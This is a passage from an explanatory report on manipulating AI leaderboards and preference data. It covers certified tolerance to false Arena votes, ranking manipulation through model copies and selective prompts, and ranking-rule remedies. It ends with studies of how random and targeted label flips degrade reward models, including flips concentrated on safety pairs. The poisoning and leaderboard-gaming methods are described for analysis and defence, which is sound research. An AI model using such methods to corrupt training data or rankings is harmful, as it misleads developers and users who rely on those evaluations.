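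On its own, this test is no safer against a burst of false votes, since 32 inserted wins can raise the gambler's wealth from 1 unit to 21. But each vote can multiply that wealth by at most 1.1, and Khosravi and Huo use this limit to calculate how many false votes the evidence could contain and still be strong enough.

They work with natural logarithms, so that the effects of votes add up instead of multiplying. The logarithm of the wealth K is the *evidence* for A. With error level α, a test on honest votes needs evidence of ln(1/α), and anything above that is surplus. The tolerance is

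(ln K − ln(1/α)) / c, rounded down

where c is the most evidence that one corrupted vote can add. If the surplus is negative, the platform publishes no claim. The value of c depends on the kind of corruption:

- **Insertion cost:** ln(1 + λ/2), which is 0.0953 for a bet of 0.2.
- **Replacement cost:** ln((1 + λ/2) / (1 − λ/2)), which is 0.2007 for the same bet.

### An example with 1,000 votes

Suppose A has won 600 votes against B and lost 400, the bet is 0.2 and the error level is 5%.

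| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence from wins: 600 × ln 1.1 | 57.19 |
| Evidence from losses: 400 × ln 0.9 | −42.14 |
| Total evidence | 15.04 |
| Evidence that an honest test needs: ln 20 | 3.00 |
| Surplus | 12.05 |
| Inserted votes tolerated: 12.05 / 0.0953 | 126 |
| Flipped votes tolerated: 12.05 / 0.2007 | 60 |

An attacker could have produced A's 600–400 lead by inserting 200 votes into an honest 400–400 tie, or by flipping 100 votes in an honest 500–500 tie. No method could therefore guarantee that A leads among the honest votes if an attacker can insert 200 votes or flip 100.

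The certified numbers are lower because honest votes also involve luck. If 126 of A's wins were false, A would still lead the honest votes by 474 to 400. If the two models were equal, A would lead by that much less than 1% of the time when the votes are checked once. But the claim has to hold however many times they are checked, so the evidence left without those 126 votes is only just strong enough.

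### Why flips cost about twice as much

An inserted win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1. Flipping a loss into a win also removes a factor of 0.9, so it multiplies the wealth by 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. On a log scale, a flip has 2.1 times the effect of an insertion, and the ratio approaches 2 as the bets get smaller.

Using the insertion cost when an attacker can flip votes leads to false claims. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the attacker turns A's first 100 losses into wins. By the time A has lost 100 honest votes, it has usually won about 100 as well, so the record shows about 200 wins in a row. The evidence is 200 × 0.0953 = 19.06, and the surplus is 16.07. Dividing the surplus by the insertion cost gives a tolerance of 168, which makes the published statement false because the attacker corrupted only 100 votes. Dividing it by the replacement cost gives 80, which is below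 100, so the statement is still true.

Whether to use the insertion cost or the replacement cost depends on what the attacker knows when acting. The insertion cost is enough for an outsider on Arena, who can only add votes. It also covers a paid rater who always chooses the target without judging the answers, because this rater never learns what an honest vote would have been. The replacement cost is necessary if the attacker can see honest votes and choose which to change, as someone with access to the database could.

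The replacement cost remains valid even if the attacker knows every future vote, as long as the bet size stays constant. This matters for fixed benchmarks, where a developer may know all the test questions in advance and train a model on the most useful ones.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof for insertions uses a second, hypothetical gambler who makes the same bets but skips every false vote. If A is no better than B, this gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

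Each false vote adds at most c to the first gambler's evidence and nothing to that of the second gambler, who skips the false votes. After N false votes, the first gambler's evidence is at most c × N above the second's. If the published tolerance is N or more, the first gambler's evidence is at least ln 20 + c × N, so the second's is at least ln 20. The second gambler then has at least 20 units, which happens with probability at most 5%.

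This argument holds regardless of when the attacker acts, what the attacker has read or how many votes are false, even if most are. No method can reliably recover the true scores once half of the raters are dishonest, but the tolerance is still valid in that case because it measures how much corruption a claim can withstand, not how much occurred.

Khosravi and Huo also prove that neither penalty can be any smaller. If the bet is constant and the insertion penalty is any smaller, an attacker can guarantee a false statement by inserting enough wins at the start. If the replacement penalty is any smaller, flipping losses to wins pushes the error rate above α for some values of α.

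Strictly, the certificate supports the claim that A has had an advantage over B at some point. If A's chance of winning never changes, this means that A is better. In one simulation, A won 60% of the first 1,000 votes and 40% of later ones. The claim that A had once been better stayed true, but the platform would have stopped publishing it after a median of 420 further votes.

A variant of the method certifies that A has been ahead on average over all the votes so far, which is closer to what people expect a leaderboard to show. It must apply the replacement penalty to every replaced vote, even if the attacker never saw the original vote. Ties also reduce the evidence slightly. On clearly separated pairs in Arena data, the variant's tolerances for corrupted votes were 3% to 9% lower than the standard method's.

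### How fast the tolerance grows

In the 600–400 example, a bet of 0.05 would certify only 68 inserted votes. With ten times as many votes and the same win rate, the same bet would certify 1,777, compared with 1,546 for a bet of 0.2. Small bets accumulate evidence slowly but lose less of it to chance, so they do better in the long run.

Khosravi and Huo therefore use 14 gamblers, with bets from 1 down to 0.011 and equal shares of the starting money. To test a tolerance of b votes, they divide each gambler's wealth by the largest factor by which b corrupted votes could have multiplied it. The published tolerance is the largest b for which the total is still at least 20. In the example, this gives 109 insertions instead of 126, because the bet that will suit the data isn't known in advance.

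The table shows how many honest votes it took, on average, to reach a given tolerance in simulations without ties.

| A's win rate | Approximate Elo gap | To certify A as better | To tolerate 100 insertions | To tolerate 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,866 | 9,908 | 13,930 |
| 55% | 35 | 807 | 2,462 | 3,879 |
| 60% | 70 | 208 | 944 | 1,609 |

No valid method can do much better in the long run. If A wins 60% of votes, the best possible tolerance is about 20% of the votes for insertions and 10% for flips. An attacker could create the same win rate from an even match by inserting false wins for A until they make up 20% of the votes, since 20% plus half of the remaining 80% is 60%. These votes would look exactly like honest votes for a better model, so a higher tolerance would sometimes certify a false claim. After 8,000 votes, the median tolerances in the simulations were 17%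 for insertions and 8.3% for flips.

Certifying a close lead takes far more votes. Arena's top two text models were 7 points apart in November 2026. Khosravi and Huo's lower bound implies that any valid method would need an average of at least 15,000 direct votes, excluding ties, to certify a lead that small, even if it tolerated no corrupted votes.

### Choosing the best of many private variants

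A developer can also gain from luck without corrupting any votes, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 private models from Meta on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

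Arena responded that the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise. Arena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Eleven points is more than the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

Khosravi and Huo correct for this choice by dividing the error level by the number of variants, V. The evidence then has to be higher by ln V. For 27 variants, this is 3.30, or about 35 inserted votes with a bet of 0.2. In the 600–400 example, the tolerance falls from 126 insertions to 91, and from 60 flips to 43. Because the increase is logarithmic, doubling the number of variants lowers the tolerance by only about seven more insertions.

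In simulations, every variant was no better than its opponent, and the first one to earn a certificate was published. With 27 variants, the published claim was false in 52% of runs without the correction and 2.5% with it. Even three variants raised the error rate to 8.6% without the correction.

To apply the correction, a platform must set a maximum number of variants in advance. Arena's current policy lets developers test multiple variants, subject to the system's constraints, but gives no number. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. A certificate based only on those new votes would not need the correction, because the developer could not have seen them when choosing the variant.

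### Replaying attacks on Arena votes

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 1.8 million public Arena votes comparing 129 models. Ties made up 36% of the votes. The votes date from April 2023 to August 2024, so the results don't cover current models. For each pair below, the win rate counts a tie as half a win, and the lead is wins minus losses.

| Claim | Votes | Win rate | Lead | Insertions tolerated | Flips tolerated |
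|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B over Llama-3-8B | 14,858 | 57.7% | 2,287 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Llama-3-70B over Snowflake Arctic | 6,418 | 65.0% | 1,923 | 1,771 | 862 |
| Claude 3 Opus over Llama-3-70B | 11,971 | 55.4% | 1,304 | 1,053 | 517 |
| GPT-4-0314 over GPT-4-0613 | 6,607 | 53.6% | 480 | 299 | 145 |
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4-0125-preview | 7,190 | 51.5% | 222 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 50.5% | 69 | not certified | not certified |

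The paper's headline figure of about 2,000 tolerated insertions is at the top of the range. Among the 20 most frequently compared pairs, only one tolerated more than 2,000 and half tolerated more than 1,000, while three had no certificate. For clearly separated pairs, the tolerance was still close to the lead, which is the most any method could guarantee.

An outsider would also find it hard to cast that many votes on one pair. About one in 121 battles in the data was between the two Llama models. At that rate, an attacker would need to submit about 250,000 prompts to be offered the pair 2,056 times, and would have to recognise both models each time.

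Khosravi and Huo then simulated attacks on three close pairs, trying to get the slightly weaker model certified as better. They resampled the real votes 1,000 times for each pair. They either inserted a burst of false wins at a random time or flipped the weaker model's first losses into wins. The table shows how often each method certified the false order.

| Method | No attack | 100 inserted in a burst | 400 inserted in a burst | 100 flipped | 400 flipped |
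|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval, updated every 50 votes | 7% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting without a correction for corruption | 0% | 22% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Test with a fixed corruption rate | 1% | 13% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Certificate with the insertion cost | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Certificate with the replacement cost | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test with a fixed corruption rate failed when the false votes came in a burst, as the theory predicts, even though the researchers gave it the attacker's true budget, which no real platform would know. It made almost no errors when they scattered the false votes at random.

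Attackers who time their votes need fewer of them. In a separate simulation with equal models, the attacker waited until a burst of votes would be just large enough to push uncorrected betting over the threshold. With 20 inserted votes, uncorrected betting made false claims in 33% of runs and the fixed-rate test in 27%. With 40 votes, both methods made them in every run. The insertion certificate's false-claim rate stayed below 5%.

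### Certifying a whole leaderboard

A 5% error level for each pair is too high for a whole leaderboard, because with so many claims, some would probably be false by chance. The 129 models form 16,512 possible claims of the form "A is better than B". Dividing the error level equally among them adds ln 16,512, or 9.71, to the evidence required for each claim. In the 600–400 example, this would reduce the number of tolerated insertions from 126 to 24.

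Khosravi and Huo use a more refined correction called *closed testing*, but on this data it certified at most one more corrupted vote per claim than the equal split did. Using only the last 120 days of votes, they certified 613 claims simultaneously, or 31% of the 1,963 pairs of models compared in that period.

Those four months included 5,868 comparisons between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers considered this pair alone, they could certify GPT-4o as better against 53 inserted votes or 26 flipped votes. When they tried to certify all pairs at once, they could not certify GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet even assuming no votes were corrupted. They could still certify its lead over GPT-4 Turbo, but against 225 inserted votes instead of 345.

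The method had similar trouble with leading models on fixed benchmarks, where each question gives one comparison between two models. On five of these, including GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, Khosravi and Huo could not certify the top model over the runner-up when they made claims about all pairs at once. The benchmarks had only 446 to 1,000 questions, too few to separate models with similar scores.

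### Limits of a certificate

A certificate does not show whether anyone has corrupted the votes. A claim certified to withstand 2,056 inserted votes can still be false if an attacker inserted 3,000, so readers have to judge how large an attack is plausible. Khosravi and Huo point out that the plausible size depends on the price of an account, because the tolerance is measured in votes and one person may control many accounts.

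The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who suppresses honest votes, and searching for influential votes cannot provide one that does. Khosravi and Huo leave certificates against suppression as an open problem. They simulated their attacks because no records of real ones are public.

An attacker can make a true claim lose its certificate. For Llama-3-70B over Llama-3-8B, this would take 1,986 inserted losses, almost as many as the tolerance. The damage is temporary if honest votes keep coming. In a simulation with a burst of 800 losses halfway through the data, the tolerance took about 2,200 honest votes to return to half its earlier value.

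A certificate for A over B uses only votes between those two models, whereas Arena's scores also depend on their results against other models. False votes in other battles can therefore reverse the published order of A and B without affecting the certificate. To protect ranks as well, a platform would have to derive them from certified pairs, for example by ranking one model below another only if the other is certified as better.

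Ignoring indirect comparisons also means each pair needs many votes of its own. In November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard averaged only about 100 votes per pair. Even a model that wins 60% of its direct comparisons needs about 200 votes to earn a certificate that tolerates no corrupted votes. Popular pairs could qualify, but most probably could not.

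## Manipulation with honest votes, and changes to the ranking rule

A leaderboard's ranking can also change when every vote is honest. It depends on which models compete and what visitors ask them, so anyone who submits models or writes prompts has some influence over it. Filters for dishonest raters don't help, because these raters vote honestly. Adding models can change Arena's scores, but not certificates for single pairs.

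### Scores and average win rates

A model's Borda count is its average win rate against all the other models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by Borda count if the data are unlimited and every pair is equally likely to be compared. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for limited data that requires the same number of votes on every pair.

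The proof uses the fact that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If A has a higher score than B, the fit predicts that A is more likely than B to beat any other model, and that A wins more than half of its contests with B. So when both have played the same opponents equally often, A has more predicted wins than B, and hence more actual wins.

The link between win rate and score can fail when schedules are uneven, because a model that mostly faces weak opponents can have a high win rate and a modest score. The link is only approximate on Arena, because it samples some models more often than others.

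Real votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because a single score cannot describe a model that writes excellent code but poor Croatian. If votes did follow it exactly, the stronger of two models would do better against every opponent, and a new opponent could change their order only by chance.

### A weak model that changes the leader

Suppose A beats B in 55% of their comparisons, which puts A 35 Elo points ahead. A weak model, C, then joins, and each pair gets the same number of votes.

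| | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| C | 25% | 5% | – | 15% |

B now leads A by 28 points, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B is ahead because it beats C more often than A does. A second copy of C widens the difference in average win rates from 5 percentage points to 10, and further copies push it towards 20.

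B overtakes A only if voters compare each of them with C more than half as often as they compare A with B. More votes in the same proportions would not put A back ahead of B, because the reversal is not due to chance.

### Adding copies of other models

Fleisig and colleagues tested this attack on their set of about 100,000 Arena votes and 55 models. For each target, they looked for the model whose copies would help it most, then added as many as ten copies with the same results as the original. The best choice is a model that the target beats much more reliably than the target's rivals do.

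The largest gain was 15 places, for a model that rose from 19th to fourth. Most gains were between one and seven places, with an average of 2.74. Models just below a cluster of slightly better ones were the easiest to move.

Ordinary additions of models have a similar, smaller effect. When the researchers removed whole families of models from the data, the order of the remaining models shifted by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of these shifts but not all.

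The simulation probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. It copied recorded votes, whereas real copies of a model would collect new ones. Any lucky results were therefore repeated up to ten times, and the search for the most helpful model favoured models with such results. Ten copies of a model with an average number of votes would add about 36,000 votes to the 100,000, and an operator could refuse to list ten similar models at once.

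### Choosing the prompts

Selective prompting needs no new models. The attacker writes prompts in a language or subject where the target does well, then votes honestly for the better answer. The attacker doesn't need to recognise the target, because the target wins more often on these prompts.

To simulate this, Fleisig and colleagues found each model's best language and added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. These 15-place gains were the largest, but as few as 500 added prompts changed some ranks. An operator might notice a sudden increase in Croatian prompts, but grouping prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of language worked almost as well, with gains of up to 14 places.

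Luck may also account for part of these gains. A language needed only 20 recorded votes to qualify, so the simulation could repeat each one 500 times. A small number of votes in the chosen language was the strongest predictor of a large gain in the researchers' regression. Small samples produce extreme win rates by chance, and a real attacker's new prompts would not reproduce them.

Adding copies first and selected prompts afterwards raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places. The researchers did not test this on a live site. The same percentage of added votes gave roughly the same gain in datasets of different sizes. On Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026, 10% would be about 920,000 votes. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are easier targets because the same percentage is fewer votes.

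### Entering the same model several times

A developer can also gain by entering copies of its own model, even if votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each copy collects its own votes and gets a slightly different score by chance, and the developer benefits from the highest. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

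The better of two independent scores is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value, and the best of five is 1.16 above. For a model with 4,273 votes, like the leader in the undated Arena table, this is a gain of about 3 points with two copies and 6 points with five. Unlike in private testing, all the copies are public.

A copy also changes the competition for everyone else, which can help or hurt its developer. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and enough votes per pair, this effect is too small to cancel the benefit of the extra chance to win. Their theorem applies to any model with a real chance of winning whose developer is not already certain to win.

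They then simulated votes using Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true values. One extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average on the Coding, Expert and Multiturn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the text leaderboard, and close to zero for the very best and very worst models. More votes shrink the gain from copies of this kind but would not undo the reversal caused by C.

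### Asking developers to rank their own models

The proposed remedy, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, requires each developer to rank its own entries. The platform fits scores as usual, then lowers a model's score if it exceeds that of any model its developer ranked higher.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,500 and copy 2 scores 1,510, both get 1,500. If the scores are reversed, neither changes. In both cases, the developer's best score is the one copy 1 earned, so entering copy 2 doesn't raise it. The platform doesn't need to know that the two models are identical.

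In the simulations, this correction removed the average gain from copies, although a few models still rose by up to about two places because the copies changed the competition. If developers rank their models correctly, the correction cannot increase the largest error in the scores. It also brought the order closer to the truth on all six leaderboards tested, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. Most of this benefit remained when developers made moderate mistakes in their rankings.

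When a developer's ranking is badly wrong, the rule keeps a good model ranked too low no matter how many votes it wins. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction only where two models' confidence intervals overlap, so that enough votes can override the developer's ranking.

Developers may also have a reason to lie. A company whose open-weight model could lead the open-weight ranking might list it above a slightly better closed model, so that an unluckily low score for the closed model can't lower the open-weight model's score. Correcting scores separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but the same two models may then appear in different orders on different leaderboards.

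On a live site, a developer could also enter copies one at a time, listing each new copy above the earlier ones, until one gets a lucky score. The rule does nothing about copies of C that someone else enters.

### Honest comparisons on selected pairs

Honest votes can be unhelpful simply because of which pairs they compare. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) studies an adversary who can only make selected pairs more likely to be compared and never changes a result. Every pair has at least a fixed minimum chance of being compared. The same pattern can arise without an attack, when a dataset starts with a few items and adds more later.

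The extra comparisons can weaken Rank Centrality, the random-walk method from "Finding and removing dishonest raters". Suppose there are two groups of 50 models, each compared with five models in its own group and five in the other. The walker picks a partner from the other group half the time. If someone adds honest votes on every remaining pair inside each group, each model has 49 partners in its own group and still five in the other, so the walker picks a partner from the other group only 9% of the time.

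The *spectral gap* measures how quickly the walk forgets where it started, and it shrinks when the walker rarely crosses between groups. Chance errors in the win rates can then have a larger effect on how much time the walker spends at each item. With k votes per compared pair, n items and a minimum comparison probability p, Lee and colleagues prove that the largest relative error is at most

(c₁/γ + c₂) · √(log n / (npk))

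where γ is a lower limit on the spectral gap and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If the gap stays above a fixed value, the error shrinks as fast as it would with evenly sampled pairs. If the gap shrinks towards zero, this guarantee disappears.

Reweighting restores it by giving each pair a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to keep the whole graph well connected. Suitable weights exist because the data contain an evenly sampled graph plus the adversary's additions, and giving the additions zero weight would recover the evenly sampled graph. Nobody knows which comparisons are the additions, but an algorithm can find, in nearly linear time, weights at least half as good as the best ones. The proof gives the full guarantee only when each item has at least a constant times √n partners.

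In simulations with up to 135 items in unevenly compared groups, reweighting kept the gap roughly constant and reduced the error. It made little difference to the error when the pairs were already evenly sampled.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit should be less exposed. If the model is correct and there are many votes, each honest vote adds information, so it cannot make the estimates less precise. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, had already developed a reweighted version of that fit, which provably finds the top items within a factor of log² n of the fewest comparisons possible.

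If votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, reweighting leaves the true ranking unchanged and only makes less use of some honest votes. If votes don't follow the model, new weights can change the order, just as the number of votes on C determines whether A or B leads.

### Giving weak models less influence

Under the Borda count, moving from 54th to 53rd place on a voter's list earns as many points as moving from second to first, which is why a weak model like C can matter so much. A variant used in Nauru's elections gives 1/r points for rank r, so moving up a place near the bottom hardly changes the score. Fleisig and colleagues cite research which found that strategically adding candidates works in Kiribati, where some elections use the ordinary Borda count, but seems far less effective in Nauru.

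The *harmonic* version of the Bradley-Terry fit first ranks models by how many others they beat head to head. It then multiplies the wins of the model in place r by (1 − β) + β/r, where β sets the strength of the change. The table shows the gains from added copies and the difference from the ordinary ranking, measured by Kendall's τ.

| β | Average best gain | Largest gain | Kendall's τ | Pairs in a different order, of 1,485 |
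|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fit) | 2.74 places | 15 places | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 | about 40 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 | about 110 |

The researchers prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain to eight places but slightly raises the average. A value of 0.5 looks like a better compromise because it lowers both figures and changes half as many pairs. The full harmonic weighting is worse than the ordinary fit on average.

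The scores also lose their usual meaning. If votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, multiplying a model's wins by w adds ln w to its score. At β = 0.75, this alone puts the first model 82 Elo points further ahead of the second. In the three-model example, the same setting returns A to first place, but its 71-point lead is twice what its direct results against B support. A platform could use the harmonic fit to rank the models and publish ordinary win rates beside the ranking.

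Another approach is to give similar models less weight. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), show that the standard fit used in RLHF is not robust to near-copies of an answer, and that giving similar answers less weight makes it robust. Ten copies of C would then count roughly as one, but adding the first C would still put B ahead. The result also depends on how the platform measures similarity.

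### Balancing the prompts

Fleisig and colleagues propose countering selective prompting by sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving every group equal weight. Many extra Croatian prompts would then make the Croatian result more precise without giving Croatian more weight. They did not measure how well this works.

Equal weight would change what the leaderboard measures. It currently reflects the mix of prompts that visitors choose, whereas an equal average over languages would give Scots as much influence as English. Equal weight could also make false votes more powerful. With 100,000 votes in 40 languages, a vote in a language with only 20 votes would count 125 times as much as the average vote. A platform would need to merge small groups or limit their weight, and an attacker could still concentrate votes on a subject that the platform doesn't group separately.

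Their other proposal replaces a model's strength in each comparison with a smoothed score. The score for a prompt and answer is the sum of the strengths of all the models that produced similar pairs, with more weight on closer matches. Repeating a comparison with small variations then has diminishing returns, because each new vote also changes the scores used in similar comparisons.

This method is only theoretical. Smoothing makes it harder to represent clear wins. For example, if similarity is measured on a scale where identical answers score 1, and the data contain just two answers with a similarity of one half, no choice of strengths can predict a win rate above 67%. This is true even if every voter prefers the same answer. Comparing every answer with every other would also take a lot of computation on a leaderboard with millions of votes.

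### Counting majorities instead of margins

The Copeland rule differs more from the ordinary fit. It counts how many opponents a model beats head to head and subtracts the number that beat it, so a 51% win counts as much as a 95% win. In the example, A beats both B and C, so it stays first no matter how many copies of C are added. But copies can still determine a Copeland ranking, because each copy of a model that loses to A and beats B gives A another win and B another loss.

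*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) compares how well Borda and Copeland withstand false rankings. In its simulations, 3,000 voters each ranked seven items. Honest rankings varied around a common order, while between 1% and 45% of voters submitted that order in reverse. With no central server, the voters repeatedly averaged their data with a neighbour's. In the early rounds, Copeland began to make errors at a lower share of dishonest voters than Borda, but its errors were smaller later on.

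A calculation for the same set-up with unlimited voters and complete averaging suggests why. For two neighbouring items, 62.5% of honest voters have the right order. If 20% of all voters submit the reverse order, the share of correct votes falls to 0.8 × 62.5%, or 50%, and Copeland starts to produce ties. Borda also uses the larger margins between distant items, so it keeps the right order until about 35% of voters are dishonest. By 38%, Borda's order is completely reversed, while Copeland has all seven items tied.

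The proven limits are much lower. For this set-up, the formulas guarantee that the order stays the same with up to about 1.4% dishonest voters for Copeland and 1.6% for Borda. As the number of items n grows, these limits shrink in proportion to 1/n for Copeland and 1/n^1.5 for Borda.

The gap between the Copeland ranking and the original depends on the data. Le Caillec and colleagues found that both rules gave the same order on two real datasets, one of sushi preferences and one of votes for the leader of the Debian software project. Each voter in those datasets ranked many items, whereas an Arena vote covers one pair, and the text leaderboard averages only about 100 votes per pair. With 100 votes, a model that would win 52% of its comparisons with a rival in the long run gets fewer votes than that rival about three times in ten, and Copeland then records a full defeat.

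*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof of the Borda link, then turns to maximal lotteries, another voting rule that uses head-to-head majorities. The rule picks an answer at random, with probabilities based on those majorities (see "Raters with their own interests, and honest minorities").

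## What false preference labels do to a trained model

The effect of false preference labels depends heavily on which labels are false. Random errors mostly weaken what a model learns, but the same number of errors concentrated on a single topic can reverse what it learns about that topic and leave the rest intact.

### Random flips

Suppose 80% of raters truly prefer answer A to answer B, and a software fault flips 20% of all labels at random. A's share of the labels falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A still wins, but the log-odds in its favour fall from 1.39 to 0.75. In general, if p is the true share and ε is the flip rate, the share in the data is

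½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, this stays on the same side of 50% as p, so with enough data, random flips never reverse a preference. But at a 20% flip rate, it takes about 2.8 times as many labels to establish the preference with the same confidence.

| True share preferring A | Share after 20% random flips | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
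| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

False labels shrink the log-odds most for the clearest preferences. Even if every rater preferred A, the log-odds could not exceed 1.39, so a reward model fitted to these labels learns much less about the difference between a slightly worse answer and a terrible one.

Smaller reward gaps also weaken the second stage of RLHF, where an answer's probability depends on exp(r/β). If β is 0.5 and the starting model gives A and B equal probability, a reward gap of 1.39 makes A 16 times as likely as B, while a gap of 0.75 makes it only 4.5 times as likely. A developer could compensate by lowering β, but that would not restore the relative sizes of the gaps.

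### Flips on one topic

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 1,000 concern one topic, and honest raters all agree on that topic. Flipping 501 of those labels, about 0.5% of the dataset, reverses the majority. If honest raters agree only 80% of the time, an attacker who flips only labels that match the majority needs 301. If the 501 flips were spread at random across the whole dataset, only about five would be on that topic.

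This calculation leaves out the effect of labels on other topics, but in a neural network, honest labels on similar questions may counteract the false ones.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared random and targeted label flips in reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The training data were about 102,000 preference pairs chosen to teach the difference between safe and unsafe answers. To find the pairs that taught this most strongly, the researchers looked for patterns in a reward model's internal activity that differed between safe and unsafe answers. They flipped the labels on those pairs for the targeted test, trained new reward models, and measured how often each one scored the better of two answers higher. The table shows the results for the larger model.

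| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, targeted flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 94.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 0.5% | 94.7% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| 1% | 94.5% | 84.2% | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| 2.5% | 93.9% | 82.2% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 93.9% | 75.1% | 84.6% | 90.5% |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen labels did far more damage to safety than flipping 5,000 at random. A developer who checked only ordinary chat would have seen nothing wrong. The reward model still scored the safer answer higher in three quarters of the test pairs, probably because nearly all the training data concerned safety and 95% of the labels were unchanged. In a general dataset with few safety labels, the same number of flips could do more harm.

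### Damage that accuracy hides

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how reward models change as the share of randomly flipped labels rises. The data were 160,800 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations. Wu trained two kinds of network, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion, at flip rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. Wu repeated the training several times for each condition and tested all the models on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

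The main measure was the average reward gap between the answer raters chose and the one they rejected. According to a curve fitted to the results, this gap halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. For nearly even pairs, the formula above predicts halving at 25%. The formula assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so an exact match would be surprising.

Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, measures how often the chosen answer scores higher, but not by how much. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at a 10% flip rate, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. A developer could easily overlook a drop of one or two points. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

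Small changes in accuracy can also hide large changes in individual judgments. At a 10% flip rate, DeBERTa ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Accuracy barely changed because about as many pairs went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two clean training runs.

To see how the damage affects a model's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. A clean reward model then scored the picks. Choosing with the clean model improved the score by 0.335 over a random answer, while choosing with the model trained on 50% flipped labels did not improve it. Every reward model, including that one, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates rose. These scores must rise on average because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of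 two, so a rising reward is not evidence that the answers are getting better.

A statistical test that compares a suspect model with a clean one detected the damage in every trial when 20% of the labels were flipped, and in 64% of trials when 10% were flipped. But a developer who doubts the labels usually has no clean model to compare against.

Raters may not notice the errors either. Wu asked 50 online participants to choose between two answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed participants the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they didn't object in 91% of these. A fault that reversed labels could therefore go unreported even if raters could review their choices.

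The experiment has two main limits. Its larger network had 2 billion parameters, while reward models in commercial use typically have 7 to 70 billion and might tolerate more errors. HH-RLHF also contained errors before Wu added any, since its creators agreed with their own raters on only about 63% of comparisons.

### Easy and hard pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the largest reward gaps (the easy pairs) left the signal largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest gaps (the hard pairs) nearly destroyed it in both networks. DeBERTa ordered 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the easy flips and 40% after the hard ones, close to the 44% from flipping half of all labels at random.

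Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close calls. This is hard to reconcile with the training formula, in which a label has the most influence when it contradicts a confident prediction. It also conflicts with a result from Shi and colleagues, who flipped the labels on the 5% of pairs with the largest reward gaps. Their smaller model's chat score fell from 89% to 58%, and its safety score from 92% to 78%.

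The two studies used different data and flip rates, and Wu does not say which model's scores determined the easy and hard pairs. So it is unclear which kind of pair a developer should check first. But both studies show that which labels are flipped can matter more than how many are flipped.

### Flips that steer a model to a chosen target

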